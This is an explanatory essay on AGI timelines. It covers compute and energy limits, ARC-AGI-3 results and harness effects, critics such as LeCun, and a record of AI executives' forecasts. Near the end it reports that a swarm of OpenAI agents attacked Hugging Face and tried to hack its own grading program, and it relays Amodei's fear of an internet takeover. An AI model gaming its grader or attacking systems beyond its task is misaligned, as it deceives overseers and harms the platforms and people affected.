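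The 2026 version updates the original to say that pretraining runs have grown more slowly than before, because companies found that reinforcement learning gave them more for their money. Todd thinks larger runs are still worthwhile, citing Anthropic's Mythos, which was well ahead of the trend on a combination of tests, probably because of a bigger pretraining run.

The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow extremely fast at first because it started so small. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on computing for the reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model. Reinforcement learning now takes up more than half of all training compute, so from here it can grow only as fast as the total. Anyone who extends the trend since 2024 in a straight line is therefore assuming that something else will replace this one-off boost.

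Todd thinks researchers will find at least one more driver of progress by 2030, perhaps a way for models to keep learning after training or to learn from far fewer examples. He points to 2024, when the gains from pretraining seemed to slow and reasoning models took over. Three or four such successes in a few years are weak evidence that a new driver will always appear, but Todd's forecasts have so far been too cautious. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026, AI had solved nearly all of them.

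### Where the inputs run short

Money is already tight. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026. Their third-quarter spending was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier. In June, Epoch AI noted that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was growing about 70 per cent a year while the cash from their operations grew 23 per cent, and projected that spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter.

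The projection was about right. According to a Reuters analysis cited in the Financial Express article *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, the five companies' capital spending from January to September was $556.9 billion, against $542.9 billion of operating cash. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year.

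None of this forces the companies to stop. All five were profitable in June, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years, and they can also borrow. The analyst firm TrendForce expects spending by nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to rise 106 per cent this year and another 60 per cent next year, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. But growth of 70 per cent a year cannot last long. Four more years of it would take spending by Fitzgerald's four companies to about $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of current US output.

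Chips may limit growth even if funding continues. TSMC in Taiwan makes all the leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced capacity, so AI chip production will soon be unable to grow by taking capacity from phone chips. New factories need lithography machines that only ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks these machines might limit the growth of chip production to 20 per cent a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, the compute available for training would grow by only about 50 per cent a year. By comparison, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

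Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, partly because developers have run them for longer. However, Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense and that the largest will reach that length around 2027. Bigger projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a few hundred chips immediately, but a new chip factory takes four or five years. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning and use, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from around 2030 to around 2035.

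There is little sign of that slowdown yet. Epoch AI based the estimate on OpenAI's computing budget growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

Electricity is harder to import or stockpile than chips. An Epoch AI paper, described in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projects that if the trend up to 2025 continues, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. According to the paper, the chips and the $200 billion cost are more achievable than the power. Developers could spread a training run over several sites, and they could afford two or three times the usual price for electricity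 because it is a small part of their costs, but someone would still have to build the power stations.

Text may also run short. Under the scaling law, at 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of its report, so they would need about 32 times as much text. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay predicting that progress will slow late in the decade, lists the exhaustion of natural text among the main reasons.

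Reinforcement learning offers a partial way round this. A model can attempt 100,000 maths problems, and its developers can keep only the correct solutions as training material for the next model. This works best where a program can check the answers. For a business plan or an essay, another model has to grade the output, and developers need more time and compute to get a useful signal.

### Why this points to soon or much later

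If AGI requires much more compute than today's models use, a slowdown in compute growth around 2030 would delay it considerably. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2030 and by 50 per cent a year after that. If AGI takes 100 times the training compute of late 2026, developers reach it in early 2030, before the slowdown. If it takes 10,000 times as much, the slowdown delays it from 2033 to around 2040, and if it takes a million times as much, from 2036 to about 2051. Nobody knows which multiple is right, or whether any multiple would be enough.

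Better algorithms would bring all these dates forward, but developing them requires compute for experiments and a growing supply of researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 by March 2025, and the whole field cannot keep growing like that for long. Todd estimates that if growth in both compute and the research workforce slows sharply, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven. He therefore thinks that if AGI has not arrived by around 2028 to 2032, the chance of it arriving in any given year will fall substantially.

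Two things could prevent the slowdown. Revenue from the most advanced models, now about $100 billion a year and more than tripling annually, might grow enough to pay for the next round of chips and power stations. Or AI might take over enough of the research to make up for the shortage of people.

Todd adds a middle case to "soon or much later". He gives 40 per cent to transformative AI within the next few years, 30 per cent to its arrival somewhat later but before 2036, and 30 per cent to everything else. He says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

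### What "waypoint" can mean

People who call generative AI a step toward AGI may mean different things. In the most literal sense, AGI would be a current LLM with the same architecture but more parameters, training text and compute. The smooth fall in loss as models are scaled up encourages this view. But much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and a system that needs those to become general is more than a scaled-up text predictor.

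A looser version of the claim is that AGI would still have an LLM at its core, but developers would extend today's methods, for instance by adding a way for the model to learn on the job. Todd's argument fits this version, and so does the recent record, in which each addition worked because earlier ones had made the model good enough to benefit from it. It is also harder to refute, because its supporters can count almost any successful addition as an extension of the same methods.

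In the weakest sense, LLMs would contribute only money, hardware and trained staff to AGI. Somebody would invent a different kind of system, perhaps like those LeCun or Sutskever are looking for, and train it in data centres built for chatbots. Video games were a waypoint to LLMs in this sense, because gamers paid for years of work on the graphics chips that AI developers later adopted. If AGI comes about this way, progress in LLMs would do very little to help predict when, though an inventor in 2032 would have far more computing power than one today.

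## What critics say generative models lack

Most critics of the route from LLMs to AGI accept that the models will keep getting better, but think they lack some ability that more compute and training text will not supply. The abilities critics usually name are coping with unfamiliar problems, learning on the job, understanding the physical world, and performing consistently.

In early 2025, researchers expressed similar doubts in a large survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran among its community for a panel report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) found that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey drew 475 people, mostly academics, but they could skip whole topics. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent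 those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share for AGI fell in that range, the 76 per cent represents between about 110 and 200 people. Respondents could also reasonably have answered "unlikely" if they expected AGI to come from today's methods plus one new idea.

The respondents were also judging the models of early 2025. Results from 2026 have badly weakened the claim that generative models cannot handle unfamiliar problems. The objections about lasting memory and the physical world are about as strong as they were, and the evidence on consistency is mixed.

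### Unfamiliar problems

François Chollet of ARC Prize defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. On this view, a person who learns a card game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than a program that plays it better after a million practice games. Chollet said in 2024 that LLMs had set back progress towards AGI. At the time, models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1, the test he had designed to measure this efficiency.

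Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, such as filling every closed loop with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle, and people take about five minutes on each.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which lists Chollet among its contributors, reports that plain LLMs still do poorly on the original puzzles. But it accepts that models trained to reason before answering have some real ability to adapt. Their scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records that the winners of the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, scored 24 per cent. Google reports that its Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent in November 2025 and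 Gemini 3.1 Pro 77 per cent in February 2026.

Some of that rise may come from practice. While checking a version of Gemini 3, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct ARC-AGI number for each colour, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. The official puzzles are private, so a model cannot have memorised their answers, but a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on those. A new puzzle then resembles ones the model has practised. ARC Prize believes this has happened, though perhaps not deliberately.

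It therefore changed the format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the third version would test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, without words or instructions. The player presses a key or clicks a cell, sees what changes, and has to work out the rules and what counts as winning. The private games differ from the public ones to make practice less useful.

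The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

S = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human tester took on a first attempt, and a is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched the human baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then got stuck would score 40 per cent.

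When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. ARC Prize dropped the games that failed this test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the average must be below 100 per cent because many testers failed to finish.

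At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra on the same day.

### Two scores for one model

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it controls how much of the earlier play remains in the model's input.

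ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its private reasoning disappears after each move. This is like playing a game with amnesia and a notepad. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own products. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grows too long, it compresses the record into a shorter version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each setting for how much the model reasons before it moves:

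| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning makes a large difference under the Standard harness, where the model has to work out the game afresh at every turn, and almost none under the Provider Adapter, where it keeps its earlier conclusions. The Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. Oddly, Astra did twice as well under the Standard harness with no private reasoning (the "none" row) as with a little. Perhaps, with no private reasoning to lose, it wrote more of its reasoning in the notes.

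ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained. The human testers kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer comparison with people on this point. Live Science reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but retaining reasoning and compressing old records are general features that give the model no hints about the games.

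Some harnesses do give hints. Researchers at Duke University built one around three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but stayed at 0 on a different one. Much of the skill in such a result belongs to the people who wrote the harness, so caution is needed with Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives that self-reported score for Opus 5 with the Strands software.

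Comparisons between models also need to use the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. With the Standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous gain for a few months.

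With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games. It now says that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games cover a very small range of skills. Their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect, and every level has a definite way to win, which is true of few jobs. ARC Prize had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not move the threshold after seeing Astra's result.

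Efficiency also depends on whether one counts moves, money or training data. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed fewer moves than people but cost roughly 27 times as much per game, and it also needed all the text and practice problems in its training.

Gary Marcus, who questioned Huang's declaration of AGI in September, has long argued that neural networks must be combined with explicit symbols and rules before they can reason reliably. Many researchers held similar views in 2025. Among those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Astra tracked the games it played in a compact algebraic shorthand, and in a separate test with access to a code interpreter,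 it wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict the movements of guards. Marcus could fairly say that Astra relied heavily on symbols. But Astra devised them itself, and his objection to LLMs is much weaker if they can produce the rules and programs they need.

Astra's results leave open whether such a system could produce a deep new idea. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* describes a test Hassabis has proposed, in which a model is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Passing would be extraordinary, but a failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models need, so the model might simply be weak.

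### Learning that lasts

An LLM's parameters stop changing when its training ends. Whatever it picks up afterwards stays in its context, the text it is currently working from, unless other software saves it. An employee who hears on Monday that a client hates long reports still knows it on Friday, and keeps accumulating such knowledge over the years. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale because it can't do this. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI panel also identified the lack of continuous learning and of a structured memory of past episodes as shortcomings.

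The usual reply is that notes, summaries and long contexts will work well enough. The ARC-AGI-3 experiments are good evidence for this over short periods, because they change a model's memory without changing the model. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only a sixth as much output. Much of what had looked like poor reasoning was the result of lost information, which a fairly simple change to the software fixed.

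But these results concern memory within a single game. The model's parameters are unchanged when the game ends, so the fiftieth game will be no easier than the first unless someone passes on the notes. Notes also work better for facts than for skills. A surgeon's written advice helps a trainee, who must still practise, but an LLM has no equivalent of practice after deployment. Even for facts, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* says assistants can lose track of important details over long conversations.

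Developers could partly address this by retraining a model every few months on records of its work. Every copy would then benefit from what any copy had learned, which no human workforce can match. But the model would learn only when it was retrained, and customers might not want their records used. Reynolds's delayed retest, which neither ARC-AGI-3 harness attempts, would measure how well any of this works.

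### The physical world

Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build an alternative to LLMs. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that he was still arguing against LLMs in October 2026. He accepts that they are excellent at coding and mathematics and says this is because both involve predictable sequences. The physical world is much less predictable. He says a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that can do what a ten-year-old can.

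His technical argument is that a model can't predict video the way an LLM predicts text. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a car drives past a tree, a model can predict the car's path fairly well but not the flutter of each leaf. If it must predict every pixel, much of its work goes into the leaves. Video generators get round this by inventing plausible details. That is fine for making films, but French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes LeCun as saying that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world".

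LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns a piece of video into a compact list of numbers that describes it. A predictor network uses that list to predict the numbers for a missing or later piece. Training compares this prediction with the numbers the encoder produces from the real footage. Because the comparison doesn't involve pixels, the encoder can ignore the leaves and still describe the car. Developers have to prevent the encoder from giving every video the same numbers, which would make prediction trivial.

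To choose actions, the system needs a predictor that also takes a proposed action as input. The system can then predict the results of several actions and pick the best one, as LeCun described in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026). In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he also requires the finished system to have consistent memory, the ability to reason, and safety that comes from its design instead of later fine-tuning.

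AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, which shows that investors are interested but not that the method works. LeCun says V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events in videos. That supports the idea that they learn some physics, but a robot would need to learn much more to tidy a kitchen. The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI argues that, under either approach, an agent cannot learn how to act only by watching video. If so, JEPA will need many recordings of actions and their results, which are much scarcer than ordinary video.

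LeCun also compares the data that children and LLMs receive, using figures reported in Kiến Thức's Vietnamese article *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. An LLM might train on 20 trillion tokens at about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 115 terabytes in total. LeCun concludes that text provides too little information.

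LeCun's comparison is weaker than it looks, because bytes measure the quantity of data and not its usefulness. A child staring at a wall takes in megabytes every second and learns very little. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the common complaint that LLMs need far more data than people do. Children hear far fewer words than an LLM reads, but by LeCun's count they take in more data overall.

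Astra is evidence against a broad version of LeCun's argument. To win the ARC-AGI-3 games, it had to predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan, which is what LeCun says a world model is for. Some games involve simple versions of gravity and bouncing. But the games are turn-based and fully predictable, so they lack the noise and uncertainty that his argument now depends on.

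LeCun's objection matters more for some definitions of AGI than for others. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, so an LLM could reach 100 per cent on their scale even if LeCun is right about robots. His objection would still matter for research that needs experiments. In Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*, Hassabis says that AI can help form a hypothesis in physics, chemistry or biology, but that someone still has to check it in the real world.

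### Consistency

Hassabis, now chairman of Google DeepMind, calls today's systems "jagged intelligences" because the same model can solve very hard mathematical problems and then make elementary mistakes in logic. According to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he thinks of AGI as having the full cognitive range of the human brain. By that definition, a system with a serious weakness in any area is not AGI.

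OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet the model scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that members of the public could finish in minutes. The harness accounts for only part of that gap, since Sol stayed below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester even with better memory. Astra closed the gap within weeks with a near-perfect score, but its performance is still uneven, and it earned less than half marks on AutomationBench, the workflow test.

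The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description because it holds that LLMs still depend on training for specific kinds of task. It argues that reasoning models do well where their training covered the subject thoroughly and a program could check their answers exactly. Coding and mathematics meet both conditions, while judging which research question is worth a year's work meets neither very well. If this is right, developers can keep removing weaknesses, but they will need new data and new checking programs for each field, and in some fields these will be hard to produce.

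Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar diagnosis to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said that models generalise far worse than people, and compared them to a student who does well in programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice, when another student does well after only 100. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because the first one's results owe more to drilling. Sutskever thought the remedy would come from new research into how models learn, not just from more scaling.

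Astra's success on games that differed from the published ones is evidence against the strongest form of this view. But two puzzle games are much more alike than a programming contest and a software project, where the requirements are vague and there is no score. Testing Sutskever's claim would require giving a model a kind of work its developers had not prepared it for.

In April 2026, according to Tom's Guide, Hassabis still listed continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as problems to solve before AGI. Even so, by October he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year.

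## Why AI companies say AGI is near

Hassabis lists four unsolved problems but still expects AGI within three years, presumably because he thinks somebody will solve them soon. The heads of AI companies justify this sort of confidence by saying that they know how to build AGI, that progress has been smooth for years, that their unreleased models are stronger than those the public uses, and that AI now helps to build AI. Outsiders can check only some of the premises behind these arguments.

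### A known recipe

In January 2025, Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no argument for this in the post. The nearest thing to one came a month later in his *Three Observations*, where he made three claims:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
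- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year.
- The economic value of equal steps in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input multiplies by ten. If one step of intelligence costs $1 billion, the next costs about $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion. On its own, this suggests that progress will slow, because nobody can keep multiplying a budget by ten. Altman's argument therefore depends on his third claim. If each step is worth more than ten times as much as the last, investors will keep paying, and he sees no reason for the exponential growth in investment to stop soon.

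AI prices have fallen fast, but the rate depends on which models one counts as the same level of AI. Altman says that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list price for a million input tokens fell only sixfold, from $30 for GPT-4 at launch to $5 for GPT-4o. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, much better.

The claim about intelligence is harder to test because Altman gives no unit for it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised to publish its progress in perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The scaling-law table above gives perplexity as a count of equally likely tokens. If OpenAI kept measuring on the same text, a few years of these figures would let outsiders see whether perplexity was still following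 the scaling-law curve, but they would still not know what perplexity an AGI would have.

It is also unclear what the recipe would produce. VentureBeat (2025) gave OpenAI's definition of AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In *Three Observations*, Altman required only a system that tackles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. The software agent he imagined could handle tasks of up to a couple of days, but would need a lot of supervision and would not have the biggest new ideas. A company could know how to build that agent without knowing how to build a system that is generally smarter than humans.

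### A smooth curve

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) argued that AI progress is smooth. He asked readers to remember how far-fetched the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, "but it's one smooth curve".

Anyone can check the past part of the curve against public tests. Extending it requires assuming that the trend will continue, and predicting a date for AGI also requires knowing how high on the curve AGI lies. If scores rise by 15 points a year, AGI is two years away if it lies 30 points above today's best model, but ten years away if it lies 150 points above.

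Company leaders also now say that progress is accelerating. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026. Altman said at an Amazon conference in December that progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and would do so again in 2027 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). If they are right, extrapolating from the earlier trend puts AGI too late. The earlier trend is still the better guide if they have mistaken a few good months for a lasting change.

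### Unreleased models

Company leaders see their models months before anyone else. Altman told the same conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Outsiders can't test that claim until OpenAI releases the models or gives evaluators access.

Outsiders can sometimes check what an unreleased model has produced. They can verify a mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it. OpenAI has published hundreds of results from an internal model, but checking them is slow. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*, researchers complained that OpenAI had left them to verify a huge amount of material for free, with explanations so tangled that deciphering them could take years.

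Private knowledge can also count against an early date. In January 2025, some fans took hints from OpenAI's staff to mean that the company had already reached AGI, and Altman told them to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025). Seeing models early also gives only a short head start. OpenAI was testing o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. A lead of about four months should help Altman predict next year's models, but it helps much less in predicting whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2038.

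### AI that builds AI

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fifteen months later, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was the main cause of the recent acceleration.

This may be the most important of the four arguments, because if it is correct, progress will outpace past trends. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check. They can test each new model and time the gaps between releases, but if the gaps shrank, they would need the companies' records of staff time, experiments and computing to find out why. The figures the companies publish mostly describe how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done.

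### The predictions so far

Axios offers a cynical explanation for these forecasts. A date a few years away is close enough to tantalise people, but most of them will have forgotten the promise by then, so a company can make it again. One way to test this is to record the predictions and check whether they came true.

The January 2025 quotations from Amodei and Hassabis below come from Axios, and Altman's remark to Bloomberg comes from Time. Amodei's forecast about code comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Masayoshi Son heads SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor with a large stake in OpenAI.

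| Who, when and where | Prediction | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son, October 2023, SoftBank World conference | AGI within ten years, ten times as intelligent as all people combined | 2033 | Not due |
| Musk, March 2024, post on X | AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | 2025 | Missed: GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale |
| Huang, March 2024, Stanford forum | AI will do well on any test people set it in about five years | 2029 | Not due, though he said in 2026 that AGI was here |
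| Amodei, October 2024, essay | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | No firm date | No company has announced it |
| Altman, January 2025, blog | The first agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | 2025 | Premature |
| Altman, January 2025, Bloomberg interview | AGI will "probably get developed" during Trump's term | January 2029 | Not due |
| Amodei, January 2025, Wall Street Journal interview | In two or three years, models that "gradually get better than us at almost everything" | 2027 to early 2028 | Not due |
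| Hassabis, January 2025, Big Technology podcast | AGI is "probably a handful of years away" | About 2030 | Not due; he now expects it in 2028 or 2029 |
| Amodei, March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | AI will write 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and may write essentially all of it in twelve | September 2025; March 2026 | Missed both dates |
| Altman, June 2025, blog | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" will likely arrive | 2026 | Apparently right, in mathematics |
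| Altman, June 2025, blog | Robots that do tasks in the real world may arrive | 2027 | Not due |

Altman's later remarks suggest that his forecast about agents was premature. In June 2025 he wrote that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived. But at the Amazon conference he recalled that at the start of 2026 people were using models for some coding, but generally not yet to build whole applications. The models had therefore probably not changed the output of many companies during 2025.

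Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by September 2025 at the latest was also too early. He did not limit it to AI companies, and no reliable count exists of how much of the world's code AI writes. But even at Anthropic, where the share should be unusually high, the company's own figure for May 2026 was "over 80 per cent" of the code it merged. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the weaker claim that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. By his account, models could barely write a coherent line four years earlier, so he was right about the direction of change.

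Only one of the forecasts of human-level AI or better, Musk's, has clearly missed its date, so the record can't yet show whether the leaders are right about AGI. It is also too early to judge Axios's charge that "a few years" is a permanent excuse. If it were, the predicted date would move back a year every year. Altman's and Hassabis's forecasts don't fit that pattern, since Altman's deadline has stayed the same and Hassabis's estimate has moved closer. Hassabis's change may reflect better evidence or just a more excitable industry.

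Several of these predictions can never be proven wrong because they use words such as "may" and "could". The sample is also biased, since people remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. A proper test would compare all of a person's forecasts with what happened, as Benjamin Todd has tried to do for several forecasters.

### Who profits from an early date

Most of the people in the table make money if investors believe AGI is close. Time reported in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, and did not expect a profit until 2029. A company in that position depends on investors who expect something very valuable later.

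Altman sometimes makes his forecasts in what amounts to a fundraising pitch. In a September 2025 blog post, he wrote that AI with 10 gigawatts of computing might work out how to cure cancer, said OpenAI wanted to build a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and promised to explain the financing later that year. At that pace, OpenAI would take nine weeks to add the 9 gigawatts that Epoch AI projected for the leading supercomputer of 2030.

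His rivals have similar incentives. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft S-1, the document a US company files to begin selling shares to the public, and that Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in a funding round. Nvidia sells AI chips, and the AI boom has helped lift its market value above $5 trillion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*.

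Sponsored content is a less obvious case. MIT Technology Review Insights' *The road to artificial general intelligence* is labeled "Sponsored" and names the chip designer Arm as its partner. SoftBank owns most of Arm. The magazine's custom content division wrote the piece, not its editorial staff. The summary quotes Amodei on powerful AI by 2026, Altman on AGI-like properties "coming into view", and an Arm vice president on how AI is transforming nearly every industry.

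The summary includes later dates, citing an expert survey that puts the chance of unaided machines outperforming people at every task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent only by 2047. The sponsor's interest shows more in the piece's focus on what hardware and software AGI would need than in its choice of dates. A reader who starts from that focus may not ask whether more computing will be enough.

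Financial interest is a poor guide to what people say, however, because it can often explain opposite statements. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told an interviewer that categorical claims about reaching AGI on today's hardware seemed "ungrounded" and "over the top". He had AI products to sell too, which might have made him more optimistic. But Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's models once AGI arrived, so caution also suited his employer. Sceptics such as LeCun, who has raised over $1 billion for an alternative to LLMs, have financial interests as well.

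Some of the leaders' beliefs also predate the investment. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he says that very few people cared about AGI when OpenAI began that year. This makes it less likely that he invented his view to attract investors. But people who expect AGI soon are the most likely to start companies to build it, so founders as a group will be more optimistic than AI researchers as a whole, even if every founder is sincere.

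The same people are also unusually well informed. They know how their latest training runs are going, what computing they have ordered and how much their own engineers rely on AI. Ignoring their claims because they have something to sell would exclude some of the best evidence available, at least about the next year or so.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI is helping to build AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

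He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He wants governments to seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He does not propose halting training, and expects progress to "still seem fast".

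Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that he saw no need to wait for legislation or for the exemption from competition law that Amodei considers necessary for some kinds of coordination. On 30 November Altman went further and called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. OpenAI said at the same time that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had come at a "real competitive cost".

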